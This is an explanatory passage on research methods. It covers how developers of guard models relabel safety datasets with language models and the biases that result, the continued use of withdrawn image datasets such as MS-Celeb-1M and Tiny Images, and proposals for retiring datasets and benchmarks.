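Developers of guard models often combine public datasets that have incompatible categories, and many now use a language model to relabel the items because there are too many for a team of experts to read. *DT-Guard* (2026), for example, starts from about 1.9 million items. A model can cheaply apply one scheme to all of them, and because it rereads the text, it can draw distinctions that a simple conversion of the old labels would miss.

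Developers give the model different amounts of authority:

- For *GLiGuard* (2026), researchers kept people's verdicts of safe or unsafe, and GPT-4.1 only added detail to items already labelled unsafe: a harm category and, for unsafe requests, the kind of jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards).
- For *DT-Guard*, the team kept an item if the model's verdict matched the original label, and sent mismatches to further voting and expert review.
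- For *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), three models labelled items from nine datasets. The researchers accepted a label only if all three agreed on the verdict and the harm categories. This settled 20,133 items, and people decided the other 12,327, or 38%.
- Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, had GPT-4o relabel selected posts from HateXplain and three other datasets. Its label replaced the original wherever they differed. GPT-4o had also helped two experts create the 500 test texts that determined which posts to relabel, so its idea of harm entered the process twice.

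Sending only disagreements to people saves a lot of work, but, as in the HateXplain review, nobody checks the errors on which the labellers agree.

Researchers usually test labels assigned by models by measuring how often they match labels assigned by people. *CHILLGuard* (2026) reports that a panel of models agreed with three annotators' consensus on 86.4% of items in a Chinese dataset. The annotators were specialists in Chinese rules on internet content, so the figure measures how well the models applied those rules. Annotators with a different idea of harm might have agreed less with the models.

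An agreement rate does not show whether the disagreements mostly go in one direction. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini's labels with people's on 7,838 texts and found 86.4% agreement. Most of the disagreements were over texts that people had labelled free of hate and the model labelled hateful. Replacing the human labels with the model's would have raised the share of texts labelled hateful by almost six percentage points.

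Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, found a shift in the opposite direction. Their company, FutureAGI, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to relabel public and private datasets for a guard model:

| Labelling model | Labels that differed | Harmless to harmful | Harmful to harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*) | 13.6% | 748 | 270 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text only (*Protect*) | 20.9% | 341 | 9,738 |

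Avinash and colleagues say that many of the original labels relied on keywords, and they checked samples of the changes themselves. If they are right, Gemini removed thousands of false alarms. But a model that applied a more permissive standard of harm would produce the same pattern of changes. The company also made a value choice when it allowed the model to change labels from harmful to harmless for text but not for images.

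The 48,218 relabelled texts include the guard model's test set as well as its training data. FutureAGI reports that its model outperformed WildGuard, Llama Guard 4 and GPT-4.1, but the comparison favours whichever model agrees most with Gemini. Filtering text with Perspective and then using Perspective to grade the result creates much the same problem.

The two rows of the table come from different datasets, so the original labels could explain part of the contrast. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared ten models as moderators on the same items from seven safety benchmarks. One model flagged 85% of the harmless content, while another missed 54% of the harmful content. A developer relabelling a dataset would get very different labels depending on which of these two models they used.

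A model trained on such labels can learn the labeller's habits. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained hate speech classifiers on TikTok comments about immigration, using labels from people or from language models. The language models flagged comments about border control too often. For classifiers trained on their labels, the topic's share of false alarms was four to five times its share of the test set. For the classifier trained on human labels, it was 2.4 times.

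This result rests on only about 11 test comments, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Because there were so few, the problem barely affected the overall score, on which the classifiers trained on the models' labels did slightly better than the one trained on people's labels. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have no reason to suspect a problem, but people who discuss border policy would run into it regularly.

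Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, cites evidence that some model biases have the same direction across datasets and prompts. It also cites evidence that models have different leanings when they label political bias in the media. The review recommends checking false alarms and missed cases separately for each category. Teams should also have people label the test set without seeing the model's answers.

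### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

Relabelling cannot repair a dataset if the people in it never agreed to take part, or if it is too large to check. Its makers may then withdraw it, as happened with three well-known image datasets:

- Tiny Images had 80 million pictures, gathered automatically with nouns from WordNet, the same source as ImageNet's categories. In 2020 two researchers showed that its labels included slurs, as well as phrases such as "rape suspect" attached to pictures of people. According to the makers' statement, quoted by TNW (2020), the pictures were so small and numerous that manual checking could not guarantee the removal of all the offensive ones. They asked everyone to stop using the dataset and delete their copies.
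- MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of celebrities' faces. Investigators found that it included private individuals and that Microsoft had taken the pictures from the internet without consent. Microsoft removed it in 2019, saying only that "the research challenge is over".
- DukeMTMC consisted of video of people on Duke University's campus. The university found that its makers had broken research ethics requirements, and they deleted it in 2019.

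Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined what happened to MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after both were withdrawn in 2019. They read a sample of about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or a derivative of it. In the sampled papers from 2020, they counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives and 73 of DukeMTMC or its derivatives. If the sample was typical, the full totals would be about 270 and 365. The researchers consider their counts lower bounds, since they could not find every derivative and did not study use outside published research.

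Most of this use was indirect. Five datasets containing MS-Celeb-1M's pictures were still available, as were two containing DukeMTMC's. Peng and colleagues also found 21 public code repositories that had offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, 20 of which were still available. Only three of the 21 repeated Microsoft's restriction to non-commercial research. A company could therefore use a model trained on the pictures without downloading them.

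Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have declined. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four public projects using the dataset in December 2022. But it relied on web searches for the dataset's name, which would miss projects that don't mention it.

Peng and colleagues suggest that researchers kept using the two datasets partly because the makers never clearly said to stop. The makers of Tiny Images did say so, but Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2021) report in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* that people still circulated and used it. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular datasets drawn from Tiny Images, also stayed in use. Their continued use is not necessarily wrong, since the complaint about slurs does not obviously apply to CIFAR-10, for example, which covers ten kinds of animal and vehicle. But someone has to assess each derivative, and the withdrawal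 of Tiny Images did not prompt anyone to do so.

Withdrawing a dataset also makes it harder to study. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of a large collection of images and captions, argues that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards because it does little to solve the underlying problems. Models trained on the data remain in use, but outside researchers lose the evidence they need to explain the models' behaviour.

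### Procedures for retiring a dataset

Luccioni and colleagues propose that anyone who withdraws a dataset should publish a report with six parts:

- the reasons, including who might be harmed
- how access will end, and which derived datasets may also need to go
- how people can appeal
- a timetable
- who may still use the data, for example for research or as legal evidence
- a check by conferences that submitted papers do not use withdrawn datasets

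They would also give every dataset a permanent identifier and list withdrawals in a central repository. Giving researchers restricted access would answer much of the objection to closing datasets, provided somebody pays to store the data and review requests. The plan also depends on cooperation, because nobody can delete the copies on other people's computers. A regulator can sometimes require deletion. Luccioni and colleagues describe a settlement in which the US Federal Trade Commission required Ever, a photo app company, to delete former users' photos and the models it had trained on users' photos.

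In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) adapt the idea of withdrawing datasets to tests of AI models. Their grounds for retiring a benchmark include a high rate of labelling errors, assumptions that no longer hold and changes in what a label means. They cite a review of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed. They would retire only part of a benchmark if the rest remains valid, and would publish a notice explaining how to interpret earlier results. They set no thresholds, so people could still disagree about how high an error rate justifies retiring a benchmark.

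San Joaquin and colleagues would also let outsiders retire a benchmark, since its makers may have moved on to other work or may want to protect their reputation. They suggest that the EU's AI Office keep a list of retired safety tests and that companies update their models' documentation to reflect it. An outside body could misjudge a benchmark, so they also propose an appeals process and a board of independent experts.

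Data repositories could do much of the routine work of recording changes and withdrawals. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends that repositories assign a new version number whenever a file changes and keep a permanent page explaining the withdrawal of any dataset they remove. Such a page would help researchers who don't know that a dataset has been withdrawn, but it wouldn't stop those who know and use it anyway.

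### Is an audit worth the cost?

A full check takes a long time. The 1,000 ATBench records average about 3,950 tokens, so reading them all twice means reading roughly six million words, which takes about 400 hours at ordinary reading speed. In their full check, the reviewers changed five safe or unsafe verdicts and 165 other labels. A researcher who needed only the verdicts could have learned from a sample of a few hundred records that they were reliable. For the other labels, a sample of 100 unsafe records would probably have included about 26 with a changed label, which is more than enough to show that those labels needed a closer look.

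It therefore makes sense to start with a small sample and check more labels if the results are poor or the study's conclusion depends on a small difference. If a new model produces 60% fewer harmful responses, a few doubtful labels are unlikely to matter, unless they are concentrated in one model's responses, as in the warnings example. A difference of two percentage points on a contested category such as hate speech deserves much more checking. The makers of a popular dataset have more reason to pay for an audit than any single user, since everyone who reuses the labels benefits.

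The other drawback is that new results can no longer be compared directly with old ones. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that companies have little incentive to abandon a benchmark on which their models do well, and that changing it can invalidate earlier claims. They also note that benchmarks are easier to replace than training data, because researchers can test existing models on the new version without retraining them. For a while, researchers could report scores under both the old and the corrected labels. This would preserve the comparison with earlier work and show how much of any apparent progress depends on the old labels.

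Keeping results comparable with earlier ones is useful when the faults in the labels affect all models about equally, because the ranking may still be right. It is much less useful when some models benefit from the faults more than others. If the team in the invented example kept the inherited rule for comparability, every later chatbot that learned to add warnings would also appear safer.
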